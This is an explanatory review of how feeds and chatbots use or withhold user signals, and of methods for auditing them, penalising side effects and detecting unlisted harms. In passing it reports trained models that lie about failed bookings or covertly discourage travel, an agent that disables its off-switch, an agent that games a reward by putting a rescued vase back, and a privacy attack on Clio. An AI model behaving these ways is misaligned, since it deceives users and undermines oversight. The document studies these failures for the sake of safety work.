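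A description of the user can affect a model's replies without any further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement with doubtful claims. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text wasn't the cause. The increase fell to 3.87 points when a long technical conversation separated the user's profile from the message. The users were synthetic, so these figures measure how sensitive models are to profiles rather than how often real users get bad advice.

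### What withholding a signal costs

The obvious remedy is to withhold the signal from the system. Users lose nothing if the feed maximises minutes, but if it maximises welfare, they lose the 0.6 that the supportive video would have added.

Withholding a signal may also fail if the system can infer it from other data, as the fitness app does with step counts. The feed gains from showing bait when a user is more than 60% likely to be vulnerable. Suppose it has no direct signal but can see late-night viewing, which 80% of vulnerable users and 20% of others do. A late-night viewer then has a 63% chance of being vulnerable, so the feed shows bait to all late-night viewers. Average viewing rises by only 0.12 minutes, a tenth of the gain from the perfect signal, but average welfare falls to −0.58, which is 88% of the original harm.

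A team can test whether the ranking software could infer the withheld signal by trying to predict it from everything the software receives. In this example, withholding works only if the prediction never puts anyone's chance of being vulnerable above 60%. The team needs to know who is vulnerable to run the test, at least for a panel of volunteers, so it may have to collect the signal to check that withholding it works.

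Designers can also withhold a signal for only some tasks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out user profiles when a task calls for correction or disagreement. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a model that remembers a user's values might be less likely to distort that person's judgement. These suggestions are compatible, because a profile is useful when someone wants help choosing a career, but a model doesn't need one to check whether their figures add up.

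### Keeping the signal for auditors

An audit-only signal gives the system nothing to exploit, and it can also make harm easier to detect by showing auditors who is vulnerable. Suppose the feed shows bait to a vulnerable group that makes up 2% of users, and their welfare falls by 6. Average welfare across all users then falls from 1 to 0.88. If welfare varies between users with a standard deviation of 3, the formula for survey sizes gives about 9,800 people per comparison group to detect this fall reliably. By the same formula, a handful of people per group would be enough if auditors looked only at vulnerable users. They could find that many by screening about 200 users per group, though a careful team would want more.

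Averages aren't enough to detect bad behaviour towards a small group of users. In an experiment with simulated therapy users, 2% of whom were exploitable, Williams and colleagues found no difference between the trained model and the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved models' results on such tests but did little to improve their behaviour with exploitable users. They recommend inspecting conversations like the ones the model trained on, since other tests may never include the cues that set off the bad behaviour.

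An audit signal can still become a target if it is used to decide which changes launch. Suppose an audit catches 80% of harmful changes and a team submits ten versions of the same harmful feature. If the audit's errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the team keeps revising the feature until it passes. Auditors can reduce the problem by counting attempts, changing their questions and not telling the team exactly why a version failed.

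Auditors also need the authority to block a launch. OpenAI's expert testers were in effect a small audit panel, and the company overruled them because the numbers looked good. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good.

### Using the signal as a limit

A designer can instead give the signal to a filter that limits what the system may do. Suppose the feed infers vulnerability from late-night viewing, and the team adds a filter with accurate data on who is vulnerable. Whenever the ranking software picks bait for a vulnerable user, the filter replaces it with the neutral video. The only late-night viewers who still get bait are those who watch it for 4 minutes. The software then learns that picking bait reduces viewing time and stops picking it, so average welfare returns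 to 1.

This works only if the filter detects bait. If it misses some kinds, the software will learn to use those, and the harm will return.

Williams and colleagues also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried four versions of this filter, and none was clearly the best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about failed bookings. The model instead learned a tactic that is harder to detect, talking people out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that got through.

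Limits are probably safer when they apply to actions that are easy to recognise. A rule that switches off autoplay for vulnerable users leaves less room for evasion than a rule against manipulative videos. But it also prevents less, since users can still press play.

### Removing the incentive to change people

A system can change people's states as well as exploit them. Suppose one piece of bait raises a user's chance of being vulnerable on later days from 30% to 50%. With a perfect signal, the feed's average viewing per user is 10 minutes plus 4 minutes times that chance, so each later day brings an extra 0.8 minutes. The feed loses 6 minutes of viewing when it shows bait to someone who isn't vulnerable tonight. If the effect lasts eight days, it gains 6.4 minutes, so a feed that plans that far ahead will show bait to make people vulnerable.

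Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to remove this incentive. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a goal for, such as someone's political beliefs. The system then scores each action as follows:

1. Choose a default, such as recommending videos at random.
2. Predict how the delicate state would develop under the default.
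3. Predict the reward that the action would bring if the delicate state developed in that way.
4. Choose the action with the highest predicted reward.

In an influence diagram, this removes the arrows from the system's action to the delicate state. The action may still affect people, but the system gets no credit for rewards that come through that effect.

In the paper's small example, a robot has the goal of reaching an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 and the long path is worth 1, but a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its actions as if the person would stay put whatever it did, so pushing has no benefit and it takes the long path.

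For the feed, the method sets the chance of future vulnerability at 30% in every calculation. Showing bait to someone who isn't vulnerable then loses 6 minutes with no later gain, so the feed no longer uses bait to make people vulnerable.

But the feed still shows bait to the 30% who are already vulnerable, because that adds 4 minutes tonight without changing anyone. Similarly, the robot takes the short path if the person has already fallen into the river. Farquhar and colleagues say that this responsiveness is often desirable, and for many purposes it is. It also means that the method protects people from a system that has an incentive to change them, but not from one that takes advantage of how they already are.

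The researchers tested the method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate, and they added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still drifted, and some drift occurred even when the recommendations were random.

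This happens because the method removes the system's incentive to influence people but doesn't prevent it from influencing them as a side effect. The method makes a system safe only if people are fairly robust to unintended influence, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability and consider hard to prove. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) therefore defines a separate "impact incentive", which covers any tendency to influence something, including by accident.

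Designers also have to estimate what would have happened under the default. Beyond a single step, they can't learn this from experiments alone, so they need a simulation or further assumptions. As a rough substitute, they can assume that preferences stay as they are now. In the simulation, this worked almost as well as modelling the default properly.

### Privacy as a cost

A signal can be a burden on people even if no system ever misuses it. Krause and Horvitz (2014), in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services*, include this burden in the calculation. They choose the set *A* of personal attributes that maximises

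*F*(*A*) = *U*(*A*) − *λC*(*A*),

where *U* is the benefit of knowing the attributes, *C* is the privacy cost and *λ* converts one into the other. In their application, web search, *U* is how much the attributes reduce uncertainty about which page the searcher wants. The cost combines how sensitive people consider each attribute with the chance that someone holding the same data could guess who the searcher is.

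Each additional fact about a user tends to bring less benefit than the one before, while adding more to the chance of identifying that user. Suppose there are eight users, and three yes-or-no facts together single out each one. The first fact raises the chance of guessing a user's identity from 12.5% to 25%, the second to 50% and the third to 100%. A fact that looks harmless alone can therefore account for most of the identification risk when a platform adds it to a detailed profile.

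Adding an attribute can lower the total score, so the greedy algorithm is no longer guaranteed to reach 63% of the best possible score. Krause and Horvitz use an algorithm that can remove attributes as well as add them. It is guaranteed to reach about a third of the best possible score if no set of attributes scores below zero.

They tested it on 247,684 searches by 9,523 volunteers. To set *λ*, they surveyed 1,451 people at Microsoft about what they would share in return for better results. The algorithm first picked the searcher's occupation, then dropped it because people considered it sensitive and the other attributes made up for most of the loss. It ended with seven coarse attributes, including age group and whether the person had made the same search before. These gave about 1.4 bits of information, while the most useful attributes chosen without regard for privacy gave roughly 1.9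 bits. A full list of each person's topics of interest was less useful than the seven attributes, and the loss of privacy far outweighed the benefit because the combination of topics often identified the person.

The survey asked about data that the search engine would use for one search and then discard. People would probably put a higher price on letting a feed store a record of their bad nights.

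### Privacy as a right

Many people think that some intrusions on privacy are wrong whatever the benefit. Weighing privacy against usefulness can't represent this view, because it implies that a large enough benefit justifies any intrusion. Krause and Horvitz describe a version of their method that can represent it, which maximises *U*(*A*) subject to *C*(*A*) ≤ *B*, so that no gain in usefulness justifies going over the limit *B*. If people have a right not to reveal a particular fact, the designer can remove it from the list of possible signals before calculating anything.

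The survey gives this view some support. About 47% of respondents would not reveal whether they had children, even if doing so doubled the search engine's performance. Using a single value of *λ* for everyone overrides their refusal. The platform that estimates the benefit also has a conflict of interest, because it is usually the one that wants the data.

Asking for consent lets each person set their own limit, but a right to refuse protects people only if the system can't use the refusal as a signal. If 80% of vulnerable users and 20% of others decline to share how they are feeling, a refusal is exactly as informative as late-night viewing was in the earlier example, and the feed will show bait to people who refuse.

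Absolute limits also rule out observation that could save someone's life. A person in a crisis may be unable to consent. Lawmakers have dealt with this by forbidding observation in some settings and requiring it in others.

### Laws that forbid observation and laws that require it

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it doesn't cover software that judges mood from the wording of an email. The Act also doesn't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so an employer's system that detects tired drivers can be lawful.

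The Act also restricts some uses of information. It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. This ban comes close to covering the feed that shows bait, though loneliness on a particular night isn't clearly one of the listed vulnerabilities.

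The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation, and separately restricts reuse for incompatible purposes. A platform that collects sleep data for an audit therefore can't assume it may also use them for ranking. Health data have extra protection and often require explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive if they reveal a protected fact indirectly, so inferring a health condition from viewing habits isn't a reliable way to avoid these requirements.

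New York and California require operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship, to monitor users for some signs of crisis. New York's law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves, and to refer them to crisis services. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a similar protocol. It also requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts and, starting in July 2027, to report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

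An operator can often satisfy both kinds of law by observing a message without keeping a profile of its sender. To make a referral, a chatbot has to recognise what someone has just written, but its operator doesn't need to feed that information to software that maximises the time users spend. California's annual reports must leave out anything that identifies users, so the state gets a count it can use for auditing.

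## How can harms that nobody listed be noticed?

The laws on companion chatbots require operators to look for suicidal messages, a harm that lawmakers had already named. Similarly, a value-of-information calculation can value only information about variables in the model. Suppose the team behind the video feed had never thought about sleep. Its model of the launch decision would show a guaranteed gain of 2 units, so a sleep survey would appear to be worth nothing.

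### The value of awareness

*The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2016) distinguishes the value of information, which comes from learning which of the possibilities you have considered is true, from the value of awareness, which comes from taking into account a possibility you had overlooked.

Suppose either a scam or a dangerous stunt will spread on the platform next month, with equal probability. Fully preparing for the one that spreads prevents 10 units of harm. A team that has thought only of scams prepares only for them, so it prevents 5 units on average. A team that has thought of both may do better, depending on how much the preparations overlap.

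| Overlap between preparations | Aware of scams only | Aware of both | Knows which is coming | Value of awareness | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Some | 5 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Nearly complete | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The value of awareness and the value of information add up to 5 in every row. Quiggin proves that this sum stays constant as long as the best achievable result for each possibility stays the same, so information is worth less when awareness is worth more. In the last row, the team could have covered stunts as well with almost no extra resources, but nobody thought of it.

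A designer can't calculate the value of awareness in advance, because that would require knowing what is missing from the list. But the result suggests that there may be a lot to gain from finding an unknown harm, even if a survey of known harms appears worthless because the same precaution is best whatever it shows. This is most likely when the team could easily fix the harm once somebody pointed it out, for example by switching off a feature.

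*The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that information can have negative value for someone who is unaware of some possibilities, because they may misinterpret it. For example, a team that has never considered lost sleep might see late-night viewing rise, mistake it for enthusiasm and promote the feature that caused it.

### Limiting changes to everything else

One response is to make the system leave unchanged whatever its objective doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show in Proposition 2 that this works if the system can keep the omitted attributes at their current levels and the proxy equals true utility when they are fixed at those levels. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility.

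In the four-attribute feed, diversity and well-being start at 6 and 7, which together use 85 of the 100 units of resource. If the system must keep them at those levels, it can raise revenue and engagement quality from 2 to only about 2.7 each. Total utility then rises from 17 to 18.5, whereas without the restriction it falls to 14.1.

Proposition 5 combines this restriction with regular changes to the objective. In each round, the designer includes only the two attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity (the utility gained per unit of resource), and the system holds the others fixed. Utility then converges to the best possible level, which the feed reaches in four rounds.

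| Round | Attributes in the objective | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 17.00 |
| 1 | Revenue, well-being | 5.5 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 18.95 |
| 2 | Engagement quality, diversity | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 19.90 |
| 3 | Revenue, engagement quality | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 19.95 |
| 4 | Diversity, well-being | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.00 |

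This does not help with unlisted harms, because the designer has to rank every attribute and put well-being itself into the objective. Under Proposition 2 the designer has less to specify, but the system has to avoid changing things that nobody has described to it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult when the set of attributes is large and unknown.

Researchers have tried to address this by penalising change in general. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from the system's reward. The penalty measures how much harder the system has made it to reach each possible state of the world than if it had done nothing, averaged over all states. Suppose a room contains two vases, each either whole or broken, which makes four possible states. Breaking one vase puts two of the four out of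 reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. A simpler rule based only on whether the system can return to its starting state would give the maximum penalty in both cases, so a system that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

The researchers tested the relative reachability penalty in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In one, taking the shortest route to a goal means pushing a box into a corner, where it gets stuck. An agent without a penalty took that route, while an agent with the relative reachability penalty took a slightly longer one and left the box movable.

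The penalty can backfire if the designer picks the wrong point of comparison. In a gridworld with a sushi restaurant, an agent penalized for changes from the starting state took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. In another gridworld, an agent was rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt but penalized for differences from a world in which it had never acted. The vase breaks in that world, so the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, and counting delayed effects, prevented both mistakes.

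*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes *attainable utility preservation*, which uses goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent some extra goals, which can be random. For each action, the agent adds up how much it would change the agent's ability to achieve each extra goal, compared with doing nothing. The agent divides this sum by its total ability to achieve those goals, multiplies by a caution setting *λ* and subtracts the result from its reward.

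With 30 random goals, the full version of attainable utility preservation passed all five of the paper's gridworld tests, which included not bumping into a person and not disabling an off-switch. A simpler version, which looked only one step ahead, could avoid side effects with as few as five. Relative reachability, as Turner and colleagues implemented it, failed the off-switch test because it penalises only losses, and an agent that avoids being switched off loses nothing. Attainable utility preservation also penalises gains in ability, but the simpler version still disabled the switch at ordinary settings of *λ*. If *λ* is above 1, the agent is too cautious to ever finish its task, because finishing ends its ability to pursue the extra goals and so earns a reward of only 1 − *λ*.

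### Can a system preserve what it can't measure?

Both penalties depend on differences the system can detect between states, so they can protect something designers forgot to list only if it affects the system's data. A gridworld agent sees every square, so it can protect a vase that no designer mentioned. A feed may have identical records for a user who slept well and one who lay awake until four, in which case the lost sleep changes nothing in the system's model and incurs no penalty.

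If a penalty keeps each person's nightly viewing close to what it would be with a chronological feed, it protects some of their sleep even if nobody listed sleep as a concern. But it also blocks good changes, such as helping someone discover a hobby that takes up their evenings.

Turner and colleagues speculate that a few extra goals related to the task would be enough when the agent sees only part of the world. They didn't test this, and someone would have to think of the goals.

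Someone also has to decide what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. Doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if a feed's default is to autoplay until the user falls asleep, keeping someone awake counts as no change.

The exact relative reachability penalty compares all pairs of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) concluded that penalties looked promising for some side effects but still had important problems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) has since adapted the idea to language-model agents by replacing the extra goals with scores from several overseers. According to *Small agents should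 know what their tools do* (2026), research on the side effects of such agents has mostly focused on testing the agents rather than training them.

### Turning complaints into evidence

People can report harms that a system has no data on if the complaint form has a free-text box. A form that only lists ten types of complaint will mostly collect complaints of those types.

A single report rarely shows whether something has gone wrong for many people. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) notes that many reporting systems do not deliberately combine reports and seem to have had little effect beyond the reports themselves.

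*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) works out when reports are evidence that a product harms one group more than others. The method compares each group's share of the reports with its share of users. Suppose under-18s are 10% of a feed's users but send 25% of the complaints about a feature, which is 2.5 times their share of users. They may suffer more harm, or they may just complain more. If they send at most 1.5 times as many complaints per harm as the average user, their rate of harm is at least 2.5 / 1.5, or about 1.7, times the average.

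A team that checks the tally every day will eventually see a high share by chance. One of the paper's tests accounts for this by treating each report as a bet. Suppose the team wants an alarm if a group sends more than 20% of reports. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1, then multiplies the stake by 1.4 for each report from the group and by 0.9 for each report from anyone else. The alarm goes off if the stake reaches 290. If the group's true share is 20%, the stake doesn't grow on average, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 290 is at most 1 in 290. A team could therefore track 29 groups indefinitely with at most a 10% chance of any false alarm. If the true share is 40%, the stake typically reaches 290 after about 80 reports.

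Dai and colleagues applied their tests to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They set the betting test to flag groups whose share of the reports was more than twice their share of vaccinated people. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. But the researchers had first selected the reports that mentioned myocarditis. They suggest that doctors' published case studies could have prompted such a search at the time. The test can help identify which groups are affected by a harm that has already been named, but someone still has to read the free text to name it.

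The guarantee against false alarms applies only to a group's share of reports, which can be high even if the group isn't harmed more than others. In a second experiment, the researchers simulated complaints from people rejected for mortgages by three large US lenders. They counted a rejection as harm if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income. When applicants in worse financial health complained most, the fastest test, at one setting, flagged groups whose average rate of harm was only 5% above normal. The betting test did better, flagging groups with rates 71% above normal, but it needed about 1,700 reports instead of 270.

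Under-reporting is harder to deal with because it raises no alarm to investigate. If a group suffers harm at twice the average rate but sends half as many reports per harm, its share of reports looks normal. The test also can't detect a harm that affects every group equally. To detect that kind of harm, a team has to compare the number of complaints with the number from an earlier period or from people who don't have the feature.

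### Finding patterns in conversations

Most people never file a report, but a chatbot's users often describe their problems in conversation, so staff can look for unlisted harms by reading a random sample. Reading 300 conversations gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a problem that occurs in 1% of all conversations. For a problem that occurs in one in 10,000, staff would need to read about 30,000 to have the same chance. Reading that many is slow and intrudes on a lot of people's privacy.

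Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic has language models do most of the reading:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for.
2. Software groups conversations with similar summaries.
3. A model gives each group a title and a description.
4. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories on a map, which analysts can explore without deciding in advance what to look for.

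Clio protects privacy in four ways. The models leave private details out of both the summaries and the group descriptions. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a model removes any remaining description that contains private information. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio can reveal harm that is invisible in any single conversation. It found many accounts asking for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but further investigation showed the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation. Anthropic also ran Clio after launching a model that could operate a computer, because the company expected it had missed some risks.

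Comparing Clio's groups with the results of Anthropic's safety classifiers showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

Clio's privacy protections limit what it can find. According to Anthropic, the minimum group size keeps rare topics from being exposed because they might identify someone. It therefore hides rare harms too. If the minimum is 50 conversations and a harm occurs in one in 100,000, Clio would have to process about 5 million conversations, on average, to reach that minimum. That would cost only about $2,400 at the same rate, but Clio might still scatter the cases among larger groups. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts. Clio's data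 also doesn't cover what people do after the conversation ends.

The privacy protections may be weaker than they look. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained artificial medical conversations. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the conversations, with almost no wrong answers. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring countermeasures.

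Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a 2026 pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies using Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Outsiders may well think of harms that the company's staff wouldn't. An outside privacy audit for the pilot failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that it didn't consider attackers with the abilities their own method requires. Wider access makes it more likely that someone will notice an unlisted harm, but it also gives more people a chance to misuse the data.

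### Expanding slowly

A team can also limit the damage from unlisted harms by releasing a feature to a few people first. This is based on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition that a system should not change the world faster than people can react.

Suppose a feature on a platform with 100 million users seriously harms one user in 10,000 in a way nobody expected. Of those harmed, 2% report it, and staff will notice a pattern after about 20 similar reports.

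| Share of users with the feature | People harmed | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 20 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 200 |

Staff would miss the harm at the first stage but notice it at the second, which would spare 9,000 people. If 20% of those harmed reported it, staff would notice it at the first stage. Making problems easier to report would therefore also make staged release safer.

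A holdout group that stays on the old version can show that something is wrong before anyone knows what it is. Suppose the old and new versions each have a million users, and each normally gets about 1,000 complaints of all kinds a month. If the new version gets 1,100 and the old one 1,000, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so the team has good reason to read the complaints.

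Comparing many measures at once produces false alarms. If a team checks 200 measures at the usual 5% level, about ten will appear to have changed even if none has. It can avoid most of these by using a stricter threshold for each measure, but the team then needs about 2.6 times as many people to detect a given change as reliably.

The vaccine data show how a staged release can give early warning. The betting test would have flagged young men about seven weeks before US regulators authorised vaccination for ages 12 to 15, in May 2021. The researchers ran the test years later, knowing what they would find, so a team working at the time would probably have been slower. But the warning would have come in time for regulators to consider it when deciding about younger teenagers.

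A month-long stage can reveal a scam but probably not an eating disorder. But with longer stages, people who would benefit from the feature have to do without it for longer.

### Slow harms and people who aren't users

| Method | Main cost | Unlisted harms it can catch | Unlisted harms it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting change | Blocks good changes too | Those that alter something the system records | Those that leave no trace in its data |
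| Complaints and reports | Staff time and false alarms | Those that people notice and blame on the product | Gradual harm, and harm to people who rarely report |
| Grouping conversations | Risk to privacy | Patterns spread over many conversations | Rare cases, and anything users don't mention |
| Staged release with a holdout group | Delayed benefits | Those that make the two groups differ | Harm that appears later or reaches both groups |

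All of these methods can miss a slow harm that affects everyone slightly. Suppose a series of small changes to a feed makes users sleep one minute less a night after the first month, two minutes less after the second, and so on. Nobody complains about a minute, and no group stands out. With the standard deviation of an hour used earlier, a team would need about 57,000 people per group to detect one month's change. After two years the loss is 24 minutes, and about 100 people per group would be enough if the holdout group has kept the original version throughout. The team would also have to ask about sleep, or at least something broader, such as how people feel in the morning. A few broad questions are therefore worth including in any long-running survey, even if they reveal little about what went wrong.

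People who don't use a product can also suffer from it. Someone may receive a cruel message that a chatbot wrote, or lie awake beside a partner who is watching videos. The platform has no usage data on these people, they aren't in either test group, and they often can't file a report without an account. A platform could easily let anyone report a problem. It could also release a feature in only some towns, then compare whole towns, including residents who never use it. This takes a lot of towns, because any two differ for many other reasons, and it fails for harms that cross town boundaries, such as a false rumour about a national election.

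## What have recommender systems gained by measuring more than engagement?

Platforms that measure more than engagement show people fewer posts and videos they dislike, and people come back very slightly more often. Large experiments have rarely found any change in general well-being. Engagement means anything a person does with an item, such as clicking, watching or sharing. Most large platforms still rank items mainly by predicted engagement.

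### How predictions become a ranking

A feed chooses a few items from a very large stock. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese platform that first narrows billions of short videos to several million candidates. The platform then scores each candidate by a weighted sum of predictions, such as how long the person will watch and whether they will like or share the video, and sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to their phone. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* describes a similar process for Facebook's short videos, where a lightweight model picks roughly 10 to 100 videos before the detailed predictions are made. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the full scoring formula on a large platform often has hundreds of extra terms.

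A recommender system can use survey answers in its ranking formula the same way it uses likes. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) explain how TikTok predicts the chance that a person would give each survey answer, multiplies that chance by a weight and adds the result to the video's other scores.

In the invented example below, the engagement score is the predicted minutes of viewing, plus 5 times the chance of a like, plus 20 times the chance of a share. The final score is the engagement score minus 3 times the chance that the viewer would answer "I don't like it".

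| Video | Minutes | Like | Share | Engagement score | "I don't like it" | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank | 1.6 | 6% | 3% | 2.5 | 40% | 1.3 |
| Recipe | 1.0 | 10% | 2% | 1.9 | 10% | 1.6 |

The prank ranks first on engagement alone, but the recipe ranks first once the ranking includes the survey prediction. With a weight of 3, the platform will give up 18 seconds of viewing to lower the chance of dislike by ten percentage points.

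### What platforms had learned by 2024

Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 participants tried to agree on what the platforms' experiments had shown. Their paper is a good record of practice up to 2024. Some of the evidence is public, often because somebody leaked it, and the rest is the participants' own account.

Ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, average time spent over the next three months fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The chronological feed also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by 70%, so it wasn't obviously healthier. The normal ranking used measures of quality as well as engagement, and the chronological feed lost some of the benefit of those quality measures.

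Ranking for quality can lower engagement at first but raise it in the long term. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, and after three weeks watch time was down by 0.5%. By three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw around 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Tests used to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks, so in both cases they would have favoured the version with lower long-term engagement.

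Surveys helped too. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added to its ranking of political content a prediction of whether people would call a post "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The survey question doesn't mention misinformation, so the answers evidently reflected more than immediate enjoyment. But the test was short and covered only political posts.

A survey's wording strongly affects what it can reveal. Several participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, because most videos meet a low standard such as being worth one's time. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, up to "absolutely outstanding".

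Most controls are used by only a few percent of users, so the default setting matters a lot. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. The few people who use controls can still improve the feed for others. Facebook used clicks on the "X" beside a post to predict what people would dislike, which raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

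### Extending a few answers to everyone

Survey answers are scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, by researchers at the Chinese company Kuaishou, reports that a question appears on about 0.5% of video views and that fewer than 2% of those questions get a click, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. A platform with a billion views could still collect tens of thousands of answers a day, but very few from any one person.

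Platforms fill the gap with a model that predicts what people would have said. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one for Facebook's short videos:

1. Show a random sample of viewers a question about how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. Turn each answer into a yes or a no, and give more weight to answers from kinds of people who rarely reply.
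3. Train a small model to predict the answer from what the main ranking model already predicts, such as the chance of a like, together with facts about the user and the video.
4. Run the small model for everyone, raise the videos with high predictions and lower those with low ones.

The model can make predictions for people who have never answered a survey, because the main model has already made predictions about them. Meta's older rules for predicting people's interests were right about 48.3% of the videos they marked as a match and identified 45.4% of all matches. The new model raised these figures to 63.2% and 66.1%.

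Predictions for individual videos are still poor. One workshop platform reported a correlation of 0.2 between predictions and people's answers. If both follow a normal distribution, a model with that correlation picks the video a person would rate higher from a random pair only 56% of the time. The model is more useful for choosing from a long list, since the top tenth of videos by prediction would get ratings about 0.35 standard deviations above average.

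These models can also learn only so much from engagement. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) asked people on a large platform whether they were likely to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. No single engagement signal revealed much about their answers. A model that relies mostly on those signals will miss whatever they don't reflect, however many answers it trains on.

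To correct for differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't, TikTok trains a second model to predict the probability that someone will answer, and weights each answer by one divided by that probability. Suppose half of viewers answer 4% of surveys and dislike 10% of videos, while the other half answer 1% of surveys and dislike 30%. The dislike rate is 14% in the raw answers, but weighting them gives the true rate of 20%. This works only if people who answer are similar to people who don't answer but had the same predicted chance of doing so. Weighting can't correct for viewers who close the survey because the video upset them, unless the model has data that reflect the upset.

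The platforms tested their models on live traffic.

| Platform | What the survey asked | Change in users' reactions | Change in how much users return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou | Are you satisfied with this video? | "Dissatisfied" answers down 0.7–1.1% | Up 0.04% |
| TikTok | Did you like it? Was it appropriate? | Reports down 1.75%, dislikes down 2.57% | Up 0.01%, from one part of the model |
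| Facebook Reels | Does it match your interests? | Low ratings down 6.84%, high ratings up 5.4% | Up, size not given |
| Platform studied by Bakhshi and colleagues | Will you return for more like this? | "Not interested" clicks down 2.6% | Sessions per user up 0.03% |

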